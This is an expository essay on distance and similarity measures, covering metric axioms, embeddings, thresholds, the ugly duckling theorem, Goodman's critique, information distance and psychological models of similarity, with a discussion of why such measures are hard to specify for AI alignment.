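# Similarity and distance metrics over concepts and representations for AI systems

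## What a distance function is and what it is asked to decide

A distance function assigns every pair of things a number, zero or greater, that is larger when the two are less alike. A similarity measure assigns larger numbers to pairs that are more alike. The things may be images, sentences, molecules, people, neural networks or states of the world. The idea of distance comes from geometry, where the distance between two points is the length of the straight line that joins them. Much of artificial intelligence depends on applying this idea to things that have no obvious positions.

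Some methods consist of little more than a distance function and a simple rule. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by finding the stored cases closest to it and copying the label that most of them have. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for software developers, lists search, clustering, recommendation and outlier detection among the uses of a measure of relatedness between texts. Distances are also used to decide whether an altered photograph should keep its label, or whether a robot's action left a room nearly as it was. How far such decisions can rely on a distance depends on its mathematical properties, and at least as much on the choice of what to measure.

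### The metric axioms

A metric is a distance function that behaves like length. Ontañón (2020), in *An Overview of Distance and Similarity Functions for Structured Data*, states four conditions, which must hold for all x, y and z:

- d(x, y) ≥ 0 (non-negativity)
- d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x = y (identity)
- d(x, y) = d(y, x) (symmetry)
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) (the triangle inequality: a detour through y is never a short cut)

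Non-negativity follows from the other three metric axioms, which are identity, symmetry and the triangle inequality. Any one of those three can fail while the other two hold, and practitioners use many distance functions that violate one of them.

If identity fails, two different things can lie at distance zero. A rule that compares cars only by colour, for example, puts two cars of the same red at distance zero. A distance of zero then means only that the rule does not distinguish them, which may be what its designer wanted. Mathematicians call such a rule a pseudometric if it meets the other conditions.

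If a distance function isn't symmetric, "the distance between P and Q" can have two values. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common way to compare probability distributions, measures the information lost when one distribution is used to approximate another. It is 0.51 (in natural logarithms) when a coin that lands heads nine times in ten is used to approximate a fair coin, and 0.37 when the fair coin is used to approximate the biased one. Anyone who uses such a function has to state which of the two things is the reference.

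The triangle inequality gives an upper limit on a distance that hasn't been measured. If A is within 1 of B and B is within 1 of C, then A is within 2 of C. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2022) gives a practical use for data sets whose true labels are unknown and whose available labels only approximate them. With the inequality, a classifier's distance from the available labels limits its distance from the true ones. Squared distance does not satisfy the inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance is 1 for each step but 4 from 0 to 2.

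Opinions differ on how much the triangle inequality matters. According to Ontañón, most algorithms would run unaffected without it, though some retrieval methods rely on it. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) records the dispute and cites a distance that violates the inequality but still performs well in clustering.

*Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (Victor, Aguilar and Waraich, 2023) studies answers to the question "is x or y more similar to r?", which depend only on the rank order of distances. It shows that if any symmetric distance fits a set of such answers, a metric fits them too, so the triangle inequality places no further restriction on the answers. One way to see why is to replace every non-zero distance d with 1 + d/(1 + d). The order stays the same and all the new values lie between 1 and 2, so any two of them add up to more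 than any third.

Requiring a distance to be symmetric limits which similarity judgments it can fit. Suppose a person finds x closer to y than to z, y closer to z than to x, and z closer to x than to y. No symmetric distance fits these judgments, because they would require d(x, y) < d(x, z) < d(y, z) < d(x, y).

### From distance to similarity and back

Any decreasing function turns a distance into a similarity. A common choice, which Ontañón gives, is s = u/(1 + d), where u is the highest possible similarity, usually 1. With u = 1, distances of 0, 1 and 4 become similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. When distances cannot exceed 1, people more often use s = 1 − d, and d = 1 − s to convert back. *Efficient graph similarity assessment method based on vectors of topological indices* (2025) likewise treats bounded and unbounded distances separately, and does not require the metric axioms in either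 case.

These conversions preserve the ordering of pairs and little else. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of 0.25 under the first formula and 0.2 under the second, so a bare "80 per cent similar" means nothing until somebody names the formula. Belanche (2012), in *Understanding (dis)similarity measures*, works out what happens to the triangle inequality when an increasing function rescales a distance. It survives in an altered form: undo the rescaling, add the two distances, and rescale the sum. For d = e^|x − y| − 1, two steps of length a and b bound the whole trip by a + b + ab instead of a + b. (For squared distance the same recipe gives a + b + 2√(ab). Belanche prints √(a² + b²), which the points 0, 1 and 2 refute.)

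Two popular similarity measures for sets, the Jaccard index and the Dice coefficient, rank all pairs identically, but the distances derived from them can differ on whether they satisfy the triangle inequality. The Jaccard index, J, divides the number of shared members by the number of distinct members across both sets. The Dice coefficient divides the number of shared members by the average size of the two sets. It equals 2J/(1 + J), which increases with J, so the rankings match. For the sets {a}, {b} and {a, b}, the distance 1 − J is 1/2 between each single-member set and {a, b}, and 1 between the two single-member sets, which satisfies the triangle inequality. The corresponding Dice distances are 1/3, 1/3 and 1, which violate it because 1/3 + 1/3 is less than 1.

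### Norms and the cosine, for one pair of vectors

When two things are described by lists of numbers of equal length (vectors), a norm measures the size of the difference between the lists. The usual family of norms has one parameter, p. To compute one, raise the absolute difference between each pair of entries to the power p, add the results, and take the p-th root. Levy, Shalom and Chalamish (2024), in *A Guide to Similarity Measures*, compute several of these distances for the vectors (5, 3, 4) and (2, 5, 7), whose entries differ by 3, 2 and 3. The table adds the cosine measures for the same pair, and a last column in which the second vector is doubled to (4, 10, 14).

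| Measure | Computation | Result | Second vector doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, or Manhattan (p = 1) | 3 + 2 + 3 | 8 | 18 |
| L2, or Euclidean (p = 2) | √(9 + 4 + 9) | 4.69 | 12.25 |
| L∞, or Chebyshev (p without limit) | largest of 3, 2, 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Cosine similarity | 53 / (√50 × √78) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "Cosine distance" | 1 − 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Angular distance | 31.9° / 180° | 0.18 | 0.18 |

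Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products (here 10 + 15 + 28 = 53), and divides by the product of the vectors' Euclidean lengths. This gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. Doubling a vector doesn't change the cosine, which is useful when the vector's length reflects something irrelevant, such as how long a document is. It also means that (2, 5, 7) and (4, 10, 14) count as identical. As Levy and colleagues note, 1 − cosine breaks the triangle inequality. For directions at 0°, 45° and 90°, the distance from the first to the last is 1, but the two steps between them are only 0.29 each. The angle itself is a metric on directions.

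Different norms can rank the same changes differently, as well as assign them different sizes. Under L1, a change of (3, 0, 0) is smaller than a change of (2, 2, 2), 3 against 6. Under L∞ it is larger, 3 against 2. The choice of norm therefore affects whether a large change in one coordinate counts as more than modest changes in all of them, and the vectors alone don't determine which norm to use.

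### Embeddings, and why the encoder matters

A trained model called an encoder turns a photograph or sentence into a vector, known as its embedding or representation. The training determines what the distance between embeddings means, as in FaceNet, a face-recognition system built at Google (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015). Its encoder turns a face image into 128 numbers, scaled so that the vector has length 1. Training uses triples of images, two of the same person and one of somebody else, and adjusts the encoder until the squared Euclidean distance between the matching pair is at least 0.2 smaller than the squared distance from one of them to the third image. After training on 100 to 200 million images of about 8 million people, the distance is approximately invariant to lighting and pose, meaning that photographs of one person land close together even when the lighting and angle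 differ.

For vectors of length 1, the choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity hardly matters. The squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so the two always produce the same ranking. OpenAI tells customers this when they ask which distance function to use on its embeddings.

The distance between two items depends heavily on the encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applied the same formula, cosine similarity, to image representations from two encoders: CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. It kept pairs of images whose similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. People could see the differences between the paired images, and correctly answered 95.7% of 300 questions about them, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" Because the paper selected pairs on which the encoders disagreed,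 its results show that two encoders can diverge this far, but not how often they do.

*Learning to Group and Order* (2026) gives what it calls an intuitive explanation that object category, scene type and style often dominate similarity in CLIP, while DINO features follow visual structure and local appearance. Similarity also varies between encoders within the CLIP family. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports a retrained version of CLIP that tells more image pairs apart than the original.

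### Three verdicts

People want three kinds of verdict from a distance, and each needs a different amount of structure.

Deciding whether A is nearer to B than to C requires only the order of the distances. Any increasing rescaling preserves this order, so the units and scale don't matter. Search rankings and nearest-neighbour methods that count votes equally need only this order.

"This change is small" needs a threshold, and now the scale counts. Schroff and colleagues remark that a threshold of 1.1 would classify every pair correctly in the few face pairs that they show as an illustration. That number does not travel. For another face system, *Face Clustering* (2017) reports that a similarity threshold of 0.7 would have declared most pairs in a second data set to be matches, so the researchers raised it to 0.75. A change of encoder can do worse. In a forum post titled *After using the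 text embedding-3-large model*, a developer describes how scores fell after a switch to a newer text encoder and left the old threshold useless. (One user's report, but the mechanism is general.)

When a distance threshold has a justification, it usually comes from outside the distance function. Raising the maximum distance at which two faces count as a match admits more true matches but also more impostors, so someone has to decide which error to tolerate before setting the threshold. The US standards institute NIST compares more than 350 face-matching algorithms at a default false match rate of one in a million. Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that, at that rate, an algorithm from the company Iris ID failed to match about 1.1% of genuine pairs in one category of border photographs.

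Treating cases as "the same" requires an equivalence relation: every case is the same as itself, if A is the same as B then B is the same as A, and if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. A threshold on a distance usually fails the last condition. Suppose A, B and C lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and two points count as the same if they are at most 1 apart. Then A is the same as B and B is the same as C, but A is not the same as C. This happens even though ordinary length satisfies every metric axiom, because the triangle inequality guarantees only that A and C are at most 2 apart.

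Kuznetsov (2019), in *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis*, calls a reflexive and symmetric relation a tolerance and notes that a threshold on the Jaccard index gives one. The groups a tolerance produces can overlap, since B can belong with both A and C even if A and C don't belong together, whereas an equivalence relation divides things into separate groups. For example, "colt" and "cold" differ by one letter, as do "cold" and "gold". *Fixpoint & Proof-theoretic Semantics for CLP with Qualification and Proximity* (2010) rejects transitivity for closeness because it would require "colt" and "gold" to be at least 0.9 similar.

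There are ways to turn closeness into separate groups, but each has drawbacks. One is to follow the chain and put A, B and C in a single group. According to *Proximity-based equivalence classes in fuzzy relational database model* (2019), such a group can contain very distant items when the data is densely packed, and adding new items changes the groups. Another is to cut the line into cells, from 0 up to 1, from 1 up to 2 and so on. Every point then belongs to exactly one group, but 0.99 and 1.01 fall in different groups while 0 and 0.99 share one.

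Ultrametrics are the only symmetric distances that yield an equivalence relation at every threshold. In an ultrametric, d(x, z) is never larger than the larger of d(x, y) and d(y, z). Victor and colleagues describe ultrametrics as distances on a tree, where the distance between two leaves is the height of their first common ancestor. But anyone who has such a tree has already sorted the things into groups at every level, and so has already judged which of them count as the same.

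### The choices in every rule

Each of these verdicts depends on decisions about what to compare, how to describe it, how to weight the differences and where to put the threshold. The formula doesn't determine these decisions, and they arguably involve value judgments.

It is easy to choose a distance that answers the wrong question, because related questions have correlated answers. *Finding your Lookalike* (2018) tested whether a distance trained to recognise the same person also measures facial resemblance, by asking people which of two pairs of faces was more alike. The distance separated "not similar at all" from "somewhat similar" well. But among the pairs with the smallest distances, which are the ones someone looking for a lookalike would use, its ordering agreed with people's only 66.43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

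A distance function can only compare what the description of each item records. If a program stores a sentence as the set of its words, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have a Jaccard index of 1, and no adjustment of weights can recover the difference.

The choice of units weights the features in a distance function, even when nobody sets weights explicitly. For example, with length in metres and weight in kilograms, a parcel of 0.80 m and 10 kg is at a Euclidean distance of 0.2 from a parcel of 0.60 m and 10 kg, and 2 from a parcel of 0.80 m and 12 kg, so the shorter parcel is nearer. With length in centimetres, the distances are 20 and 2, so the heavier parcel is nearer. The Gower distance in the guide by Levy and colleagues divides each difference by the range of that feature, which removes the units but makes the weights depend on which other parcels are in the data.

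A designer can also avoid adding centimetres to kilograms by giving each feature its own threshold, an approach that *Defining rough sets using tolerances compatible with an equivalence* (2018) sets out formally. Two parcels then count as similar if, say, their lengths differ by at most 5 cm and their weights by at most 500 g. The designer no longer has to decide how much difference in length equals a given difference in weight, but does have to justify both thresholds.

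## Why no measure of similarity is neutral

A designer can't avoid having to justify weights and thresholds by simply counting all the properties that two things share, because every pair of distinct things shares the same number. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969. The result is known as the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as another swan is.

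### The ugly duckling theorem

A green square, a red square and a red circle can serve as an example. In the theorem, a property is a predicate, a condition that each object either meets or fails, and two predicates count as one if they are true of the same objects. Three objects therefore allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates, each of which can be described in ordinary words.

| Predicate | Green square | Red square | Red circle |
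|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | no | no | no |
| Green | yes | no | no |
| Red and square | no | yes | no |
| Round | no | no | yes |
| Square | yes | yes | no |
| Red | no | yes | yes |
| Green or round | yes | no | yes |
| Red or green | yes | yes | yes |

The two squares share "square" and "red or green". The two red things share "red" and "red or green". The green square and the red circle, which look least alike, share "green or round" and "red or green". Every pair therefore shares two predicates. For each pair, another four predicates hold of only one member, and the remaining two hold of neither. For the two squares, the four are "green", "red and square", "red" and "green or round".

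For n objects, a predicate that holds of both x and y assigns "yes" to those two and either "yes" or "no" to each of the other n − 2. There are 2^(n−2) such predicates, whichever two objects x and y are. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) states the theorem in this form.

Only weighting the predicates can break the tie. Suppose similarity is the total weight of the predicates two objects share. "Red or green" adds the same amount to every pair, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Each pair also shares one predicate that the other pairs don't: "square", "red" or "green or round". Whoever sets those three weights can produce any ranking of the three pairs.

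Dropping "green or round" because it doesn't seem like a real property means giving it a weight of zero. The green square and the red circle then come out least alike, as expected, but the predicate's clumsy wording doesn't justify that weight, since clumsiness depends on the language. A language could have a basic word "ground" for things that are green or round, and no basic word for red. Its speakers would have to define "red", among these three objects, as "square or ground but not both". They would describe the green square as square and ground, the red square as square and not ground, and the red circle as ground and not square. For them, the two red things would differ in both respects and be the least similar pair.

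The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already used this trick on induction with his invented colour "grue", which applies to green things observed before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue, so the observations alone give no reason to prefer one word over the other. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) offers a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

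Many philosophers reply that predicates aren't all equal. *Natural Properties*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts "being green" with "being grue", and "being electrically charged" with "being electrically charged and not part of a fish". Few people would call it arbitrary to prefer the first of each pair. The theorem is compatible with that preference, and shows only that the preference must come from something other than counting predicates.

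*Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* (2013) cites the psychologist Hahn for another reply. Any two objects have endlessly many properties in common, but a mental representation of an object has only a limited number of dimensions, so the endless list is not a problem if similarity compares representations. This is correct, and it applies equally to a face encoder that outputs 128 numbers. But evolution, upbringing or training has already selected those dimensions before anyone computes a distance.

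### Goodman's argument, and a verdict that flips

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Goodman (1972) considers several definitions of similarity and rejects each one. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything. If they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. If similarity increases with the number of shared properties, every pair is equally similar, because every pair shares the same number, as counted above. The remaining option is to add up the importance of the shared properties, but Goodman calls importance "a highly volatile matter".

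Nelson Goodman gives the example of luggage at an airport check-in. A spectator may group the bags by shape, size or colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about destination and owner. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds colourless hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water with a drop of red dye. Most people would group the two clear liquids together, but for a thirsty person the first and third are more alike because both are drinkable.

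Goodman compares "similar" with "moves". Things move only relative to a frame of reference, and they are similar only in some respect. But he thinks that specifying the frame completes a statement about motion, whereas specifying the respect makes the word "similar" redundant. For example, "These bags are similar in having the same destination" means only that they have the same destination.

Even a single measurable dimension doesn't always settle which things are more similar. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D beside it than to the C an octave above, but Goodman asks whether it is therefore more like the D. People describe men and women singing a tune an octave apart as singing "in unison", which suggests that the two Cs may be more alike.

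The three coloured shapes show how little it takes to change a verdict. Let colour have weight w and shape have weight 1 − w, with w strictly between 0 and 1, and define

d = w × (1 if the colours differ, otherwise 0) + (1 − w) × (1 if the shapes differ, otherwise 0).

| | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square to green square | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Red square to red circle | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
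| Green square to red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The red square is closer to the green square when w, the weight on colour, is below 0.5, and closer to the red circle when w is above 0.5. A child fitting blocks through shaped holes needs a low w, and someone matching paint needs a high one.

Even setting w = 0.5 is not neutral, because it treats a change of colour as exactly as important as a change of shape. The effect of equal weighting also depends on how the designer divides the objects into features. If the designer records hue, brightness and outline as three equally weighted features, and the red and green samples differ in both hue and brightness, colour counts for two thirds of the total and the red circle is judged more similar.

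No value of w makes the green square and the red circle the closest pair. This follows from the earlier choice to record colour and shape, and not "ground".

### Value-laden or merely vague

People disagree about similarity for two reasons, which call for different remedies. First, they may disagree about which respects count and by how much. The distance is then value-laden, because those choices depend on what somebody cares about. Second, they may agree on the respects and their weights but still not know how close two things must be to count as similar, because the word "similar" is vague.

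The classic argument about vagueness is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, so after removing grains one at a time, the last grain should be a heap too. In a version with colours, a row of 601 patches runs from pure red (0° on a colour wheel) to yellow (60°) in steps of a tenth of a degree, and nobody can tell neighbouring patches apart.

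1. The first patch is red.
2. If a patch is red, so is a neighbour that nobody can tell from it.
3. Therefore, after 600 applications of the second premise, the yellow patch is red.

The conclusion is false and the first premise is true, so we have to reject the second premise. But it is hard to say where it fails, because a boundary at 20.0° seems no more justified than one at 20.1°. Some philosophers hold that red has a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it is, others that redness comes in degrees, and others that the patches in the middle are neither definitely red nor definitely not red.

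Everybody here agrees to compare the patches by hue and puts them in the same order. They disagree only about where to set the cutoff. An engineer can often handle this disagreement by choosing 20°, or by sending everything between 15° and 25° to a person. The cutoff is arbitrary, but it affects only borderline cases.

A disagreement about w is different. With w = 0.1 the distance between the two squares is 0.1, and with w = 0.9 it is 0.9. Neither designer regards this as a borderline case, and moving the threshold can't reconcile them because they rank the pairs in opposite orders. A useful test is therefore whether people who disagree about what is "similar" would still rank the pairs the same way. If they would, only the threshold is at issue. (The threshold can involve values as well, as it does in face matching, but then the values concern the costs of errors and not what resemblance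 consists in.)

### The claim that distance functions are hard

*Distance Functions are Hard*, a 2019 LessWrong forum post by Grue_Slinky, draws on these difficulties to warn researchers against treating a problem as nearly solved once it seems to need only a distance. Several open problems in the theory of AI seem to be like this. They require a way to say which possible world is closest to the actual one, when two algorithms are nearly the same, or how far an agent has changed its surroundings. The post argues that the distance people want in such cases is probably value-laden. Defining it would then be as hard as value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, so reducing a problem to finding the distance would be no progress. The post calls this a wrong-way reduction.

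Its author presents this as a soft guideline held with medium confidence, and the evidence doesn't justify more. Part of the evidence is a survey of the *Encyclopedia of Distances*, a reference book of more than 700 pages, on which the author admits to not having spent much time. The author found that most of the applied distances in it were the obvious ones given the mathematics already in place, and that virtually none in the social science part clarified a fuzzy concept. The rest of the evidence comes from a 2018 workshop, where four or five people spent a couple of hours trying to define when two algorithms are similar and failed.

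In that attempt, the group worked with mathematical proofs, which correspond closely to programs, and proposed that two proofs rest on the same ideas if a chain of small edits leads from one to the other, with a valid proof at every step. But a theorem can have a long proof A and a completely different one-line proof B. Adding B to the end of A is a small edit. Deleting A a few lines at a time then leaves a valid proof at every step, because B alone proves the theorem. The chain ends at B, so the definition fails because it counts A and B as resting on the same ideas.

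This is a sorites argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone's values. Even if everyone in the group had agreed on what makes two proofs alike, chaining small steps would still have merged them. The post's example therefore shows that a chain of close pairs can link proofs that aren't the same. Supporting the post's headline claim, that the wanted distance is value-laden, would take cases in which people disagree about which respects matter.

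The first commenters objected that machine learning uses distance functions successfully, as in face recognition, and that the real lesson is that hand-written rules are brittle. Grue_Slinky sensibly accepted much of this and narrowed the claim to fully specified distance functions, mainly in research that tries to model agents formally. But the training examples determine the respects in which a learned distance compares things. FaceNet's designers had already decided that two photographs of one person should be close. Someone still has to make that judgment, even though training removes the need to write it as a formula.

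### Different tasks, different agents

Another commenter on *Distance Functions are Hard* doubted that anybody needs a single correct distance, since a person can use the distance by air for some purposes and the travel time for others. This seems right, and it limits the post's claim considerably. Once a task is fixed, it may be clear which respects count, and finding a distance is then real progress. The reply helps less when the task is open-ended. Somebody who wants a robot to leave "everything that matters" nearly unchanged hasn't yet specified a task that could determine a distance.

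One commenter proposed a thought experiment in which each possible set of goals is represented by a powerful AI that has those goals. The commenter suggested that almost all of these AIs could agree on one metric to use in their thinking, with each losing very little, although they could never agree on goals. If the metric introduced a bias, each AI could correct for it. Someone replied that "almost all" assumes a way of weighting the possible goals, which itself depends on values.

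The coloured shapes give a more concrete reason for doubt. Two agents, one with w = 0.3 and the other with w = 0.7, can agree to record colour and shape separately, and each can then compute its own distance. But if they agree to record only the single number d with w = 0.5, both comparisons come out at 0.5, and neither agent can tell from that number which difference was in colour. The commenter's proposal is plausible for a metric that helps an agent search or organise its memory, where a poor fit only wastes some computing time. It is much less plausible for a metric used to decide whether a change was small, because there the number alone determines the answer.

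### Similarity as a discovery

The philosopher W. V. Quine, a contemporary of Goodman, agreed that the general notion of similarity is obscure but thought that inquiry improves it. *Natural Kinds* (Quine, 1969) starts from people's innate ability to sort things into kinds. Quine suggests that natural selection produced this sense of similarity, because creatures that grouped things usefully made better predictions (passage reprinted in the blog post *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). In his account, science then replaces the innate sense with better standards. For example, colour dominates the innate sense of similarity, but Quine calls it "undistinguished in cosmic circles".

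According to Khalidi's *Naturalizing Kinds*, Quine expected each mature science to define its own notion of similarity. Chemists would compare samples by their molecules, and biologists would compare organisms by their common ancestors or genes. A general notion of similarity would then disappear from science.

A good basis for comparison is one from which many other shared properties follow. This test is the best answer to the suspicion that all weightings are equally arbitrary, because it doesn't depend on taste. Khalidi gives an example from John Stuart Mill. Linnaeus classified plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers, and botanists abandoned the system because plants that match in those numbers have little else in common.

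But the test assumes that the purpose is prediction and explanation, and even then it doesn't single out one distance. Mill also observed that a geologist sorts fossils by period while a zoologist sorts them by family. The two classifications support predictions about different things. For other purposes, such as a court deciding whether two defendants deserve the same sentence, predictive success isn't enough to determine the answer, though it can inform it.

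*Similarity After Goodman* (Decock and Douven, 2010) argues that Goodman's critique of similarity contains valuable insights but doesn't justify dismissing the notion. It draws on two theories from psychology. Amos Tversky, whose experiments challenged the idea that similarity judgments behave like distances, modelled similarity by weighing shared features against distinctive ones. Peter Gärdenfors models it as closeness in a space whose dimensions, such as hue or size, can stretch or shrink with the context.

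Both theories turn the volatility that troubled Goodman into a parameter. The pilot and the passenger can use one function with different weights, and a psychologist who knows the weights can predict how each will group the bags. The weighting also weakens Goodman's charge of redundancy. "Similar in destination" reduces to having the same destination, but a weighted total over five features doesn't reduce to any one property that two bags share. The defence shows that similarity is usable once somebody supplies the weights, but it gives no reason to think that one set of weights suits everybody.

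The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed a more ambitious hope, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the physical world lends itself to certain summaries, and very different learners, human or artificial, will converge on them. For example, a flask of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but temperature, pressure and volume capture nearly everything about it that matters at a distance. If concepts such as "tree" or "person" are summaries of this kind, a capable AI would compare things in roughly the same respects as people do, without anyone having to list those respects.

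Commenters on *Distance Functions are Hard* debated a related idea. One expected that a system would need many human concepts to predict large amounts of human data. Another replied that adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that a model misclassifies, suggest that apparently similar concepts may differ in ways nobody notices. This disagreement is empirical, and the hand-picked image pairs on which CLIP and DINOv2 disagree are only mild evidence against the simplest form of convergence.

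If the hypothesis is true, complete convergence would settle a great deal by fixing which properties to compare, but it wouldn't fix how to weigh a difference in one property against a difference in another. Suppose every learner describes the gas by temperature and pressure. One flask is at 20 °C and 1 bar, a second is at 25 °C and 1 bar, and a third is at 20 °C and 1.2 bar. Whether the first flask is closer to the second or to the third depends on whether one is worried about a melting seal or a burst flask.

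### Information distance

The strongest formal candidate for a neutral distance avoids choosing respects by considering every regularity that a computer program could exploit. It builds on Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of bits x, K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as input. As Imafuku reports, Bennett, Gács and colleagues defined the information distance as

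E(x, y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}.

Two strings are close if a short program turns each into the other. The raw distance takes no account of size. Two genomes of a million bits may need 1,000 bits of corrections to turn one into the other, and two unrelated strings of 1,000 random bits are also about 1,000 apart. The normalised information distance therefore divides by the complexity of the more complex string:

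NID(x, y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

If each genome has a complexity of about a million bits, the genomes are now 0.001 apart. The random strings are about 1 apart, which is roughly the maximum.

Information distance is attractive because of a theorem that it is universal, but *Information Distance a Primer* (2012) stresses that this holds only with respect to a certain class of distance functions. A distance D in this class must be computable, at least by successive approximation from above, and roughly no more than 2^k other strings may lie within distance k of any string. For every such D there is a constant c, the same for all pairs, such that the information distance E satisfies E(x, y) ≤ D(x, y) + c. This is because a program given x can list the strings within distance k of it, and since there are at most about 2^k of them, about k bits are enough to specify which one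 is y. So if any distance in the class puts two strings close together, information distance does too, up to the constant. The normalised version has a similar guarantee among normalised distances.

This result is impressive, but a universal measure isn't neutral in the sense a designer wants. Information distance in effect compares each pair in whatever respect makes the two look most alike. A photograph and its negative are almost identical by this measure, since "invert every pixel" is a very short program. So are two long contracts that differ only in the word "not". Someone checking whether a change was harmless needs to compare the versions in the respects that matter, and a small information distance shows only that they are close in some respect.

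Random detail causes the opposite trouble, because every bit counts equally, whether or not anybody cares about it. Suppose a photograph contains 20,000 bits of describable scene and 2,000,000 bits of random sensor noise. A second photograph of the same scene has fresh noise, which no program can derive from the first, so the normalised distance is about 2,000,000 / 2,020,000, or 0.99. That is barely less than the distance to a photograph of an unrelated scene, which is 1. If somebody pasted the first photograph's noise onto the unrelated scene, the distance would fall to 20,000 / 2,020,000, or 0.01.

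Nobody can compute the distance exactly, either. Suppose a program could calculate K. Then another short program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, people substitute the length of a compressed file for K, and the choice of compressor determines which regularities count. The common compressor gzip finds repetitions only within a window of about 32 kilobytes. Two identical 100-kilobyte files of random data come out almost as far apart as possible, because each piece of the second file is 100 kilobytes away from its match in the first.

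The definition also depends on the choice of universal computer. Switching computers changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one computer simulate the other. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but for any particular pair it may be larger than the distance being measured. An engineer could give a universal computer a two-bit instruction that outputs x when given y, and y when given x. The computer would still be universal, but the distance between x and y would now be small.

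The choice of computer plays the same role as the weights in Watanabe's theorem. Imafuku's preprint makes this connection explicit by treating predicates as programs and giving a program of length L the weight e^(−βL), where β controls how strongly the measure favours short programs. When β is zero, all predicates count equally and Watanabe's tie returns. As β grows, the shortest programs dominate, and Imafuku derives information distance in the limit. That last step looks doubtful under his definitions, because one short program that generates the whole collection of objects would cover every pair and make all pairs equally close. The framework is still useful for showing that information distance assumes short descriptions deserve more weight, and that the choice of computer determines which descriptions are short.

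Finally, information distance applies only to things that can be written out as data. *Similarity of Objects and the Meaning of Words* contrasts the genome of a mouse or the text of *War and Peace*, which a computer can hold in full, with words like "home" and "red", which get their meaning from people's shared background knowledge. It allows a separate objective similarity for each feature of the first kind, but treats the similarity of words like "home" as inherently subjective, so any measure of it has to start from what people know and how they judge.

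## How people judge similarity, and how a distance is fitted to their judgments

Psychologists have collected judgments of similarity for decades and explained them with two kinds of model. Geometric models represent concepts as points in a space, where similarity falls as distance grows. Feature models represent concepts as sets of features, some of which two concepts may share. Most methods that fit a distance to human judgments use a geometric model, although some of the best-known experiments on similarity are evidence against such models.

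### Points in a psychological space

Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, studied how learning about one thing carries over to others. Someone who falls ill after eating a mushroom will avoid other mushrooms too, especially similar ones. Shepard represented things as points in a "psychological space", where the probability that a response to one thing carries over to another depends on the distance between them. Researchers usually find the positions with multidimensional scaling, which doesn't require them to name the dimensions in advance. They collect a similarity rating for every pair, and an algorithm moves the points until pairs with higher ratings lie closer together.

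In these spaces the probability falls roughly exponentially with distance. For example, e^(−d) is 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.05 at 3. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) summarises the explanation. The person assumes that the harmful mushrooms occupy some region of the space, and knows only that the region includes the one already eaten. On a single dimension, a region of length L that includes the first mushroom also includes another at distance d with probability 1 − d/L, or zero if d is greater than L. If L is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4, the probability averages 0.42 at a distance of 1, 0.17 at 2 and 0.08 at 3. So uncertainty about the size of the region is enough to give a curve that drops steeply and then flattens.

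Shepard's evidence came from simple stimuli such as colours and Morse code signals. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. They used 214,200 existing similarity ratings and collected 390,819 judgments of generalisation from 2,406 people in the US. A typical question was how likely one animal is to have an enzyme if another animal has it. They conclude that the law also holds for these photographs. However, they tested only the shape of the curve, because multidimensional scaling had already put similar pairs close together.

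Ratings of similarity and of generalisation also differed, with a correlation of 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables. A distance fitted to how alike two vegetables seem would therefore poorly predict which hidden properties people expect them to share.

*Similarity and Contrast on Conceptual Spaces for Pertinent Description Generation*, by Sileno, Bloch and colleagues, explains how Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces adds categories to the geometry. Dimensions that people can't perceive separately, such as hue, brightness and saturation, form a domain. A property such as "red" is a convex region of a domain, so any shade between two red shades is also red. A concept such as "apple" combines regions from several domains, with a prototype at the centre. One way to draw the boundaries is to assign every point to its nearest prototype.

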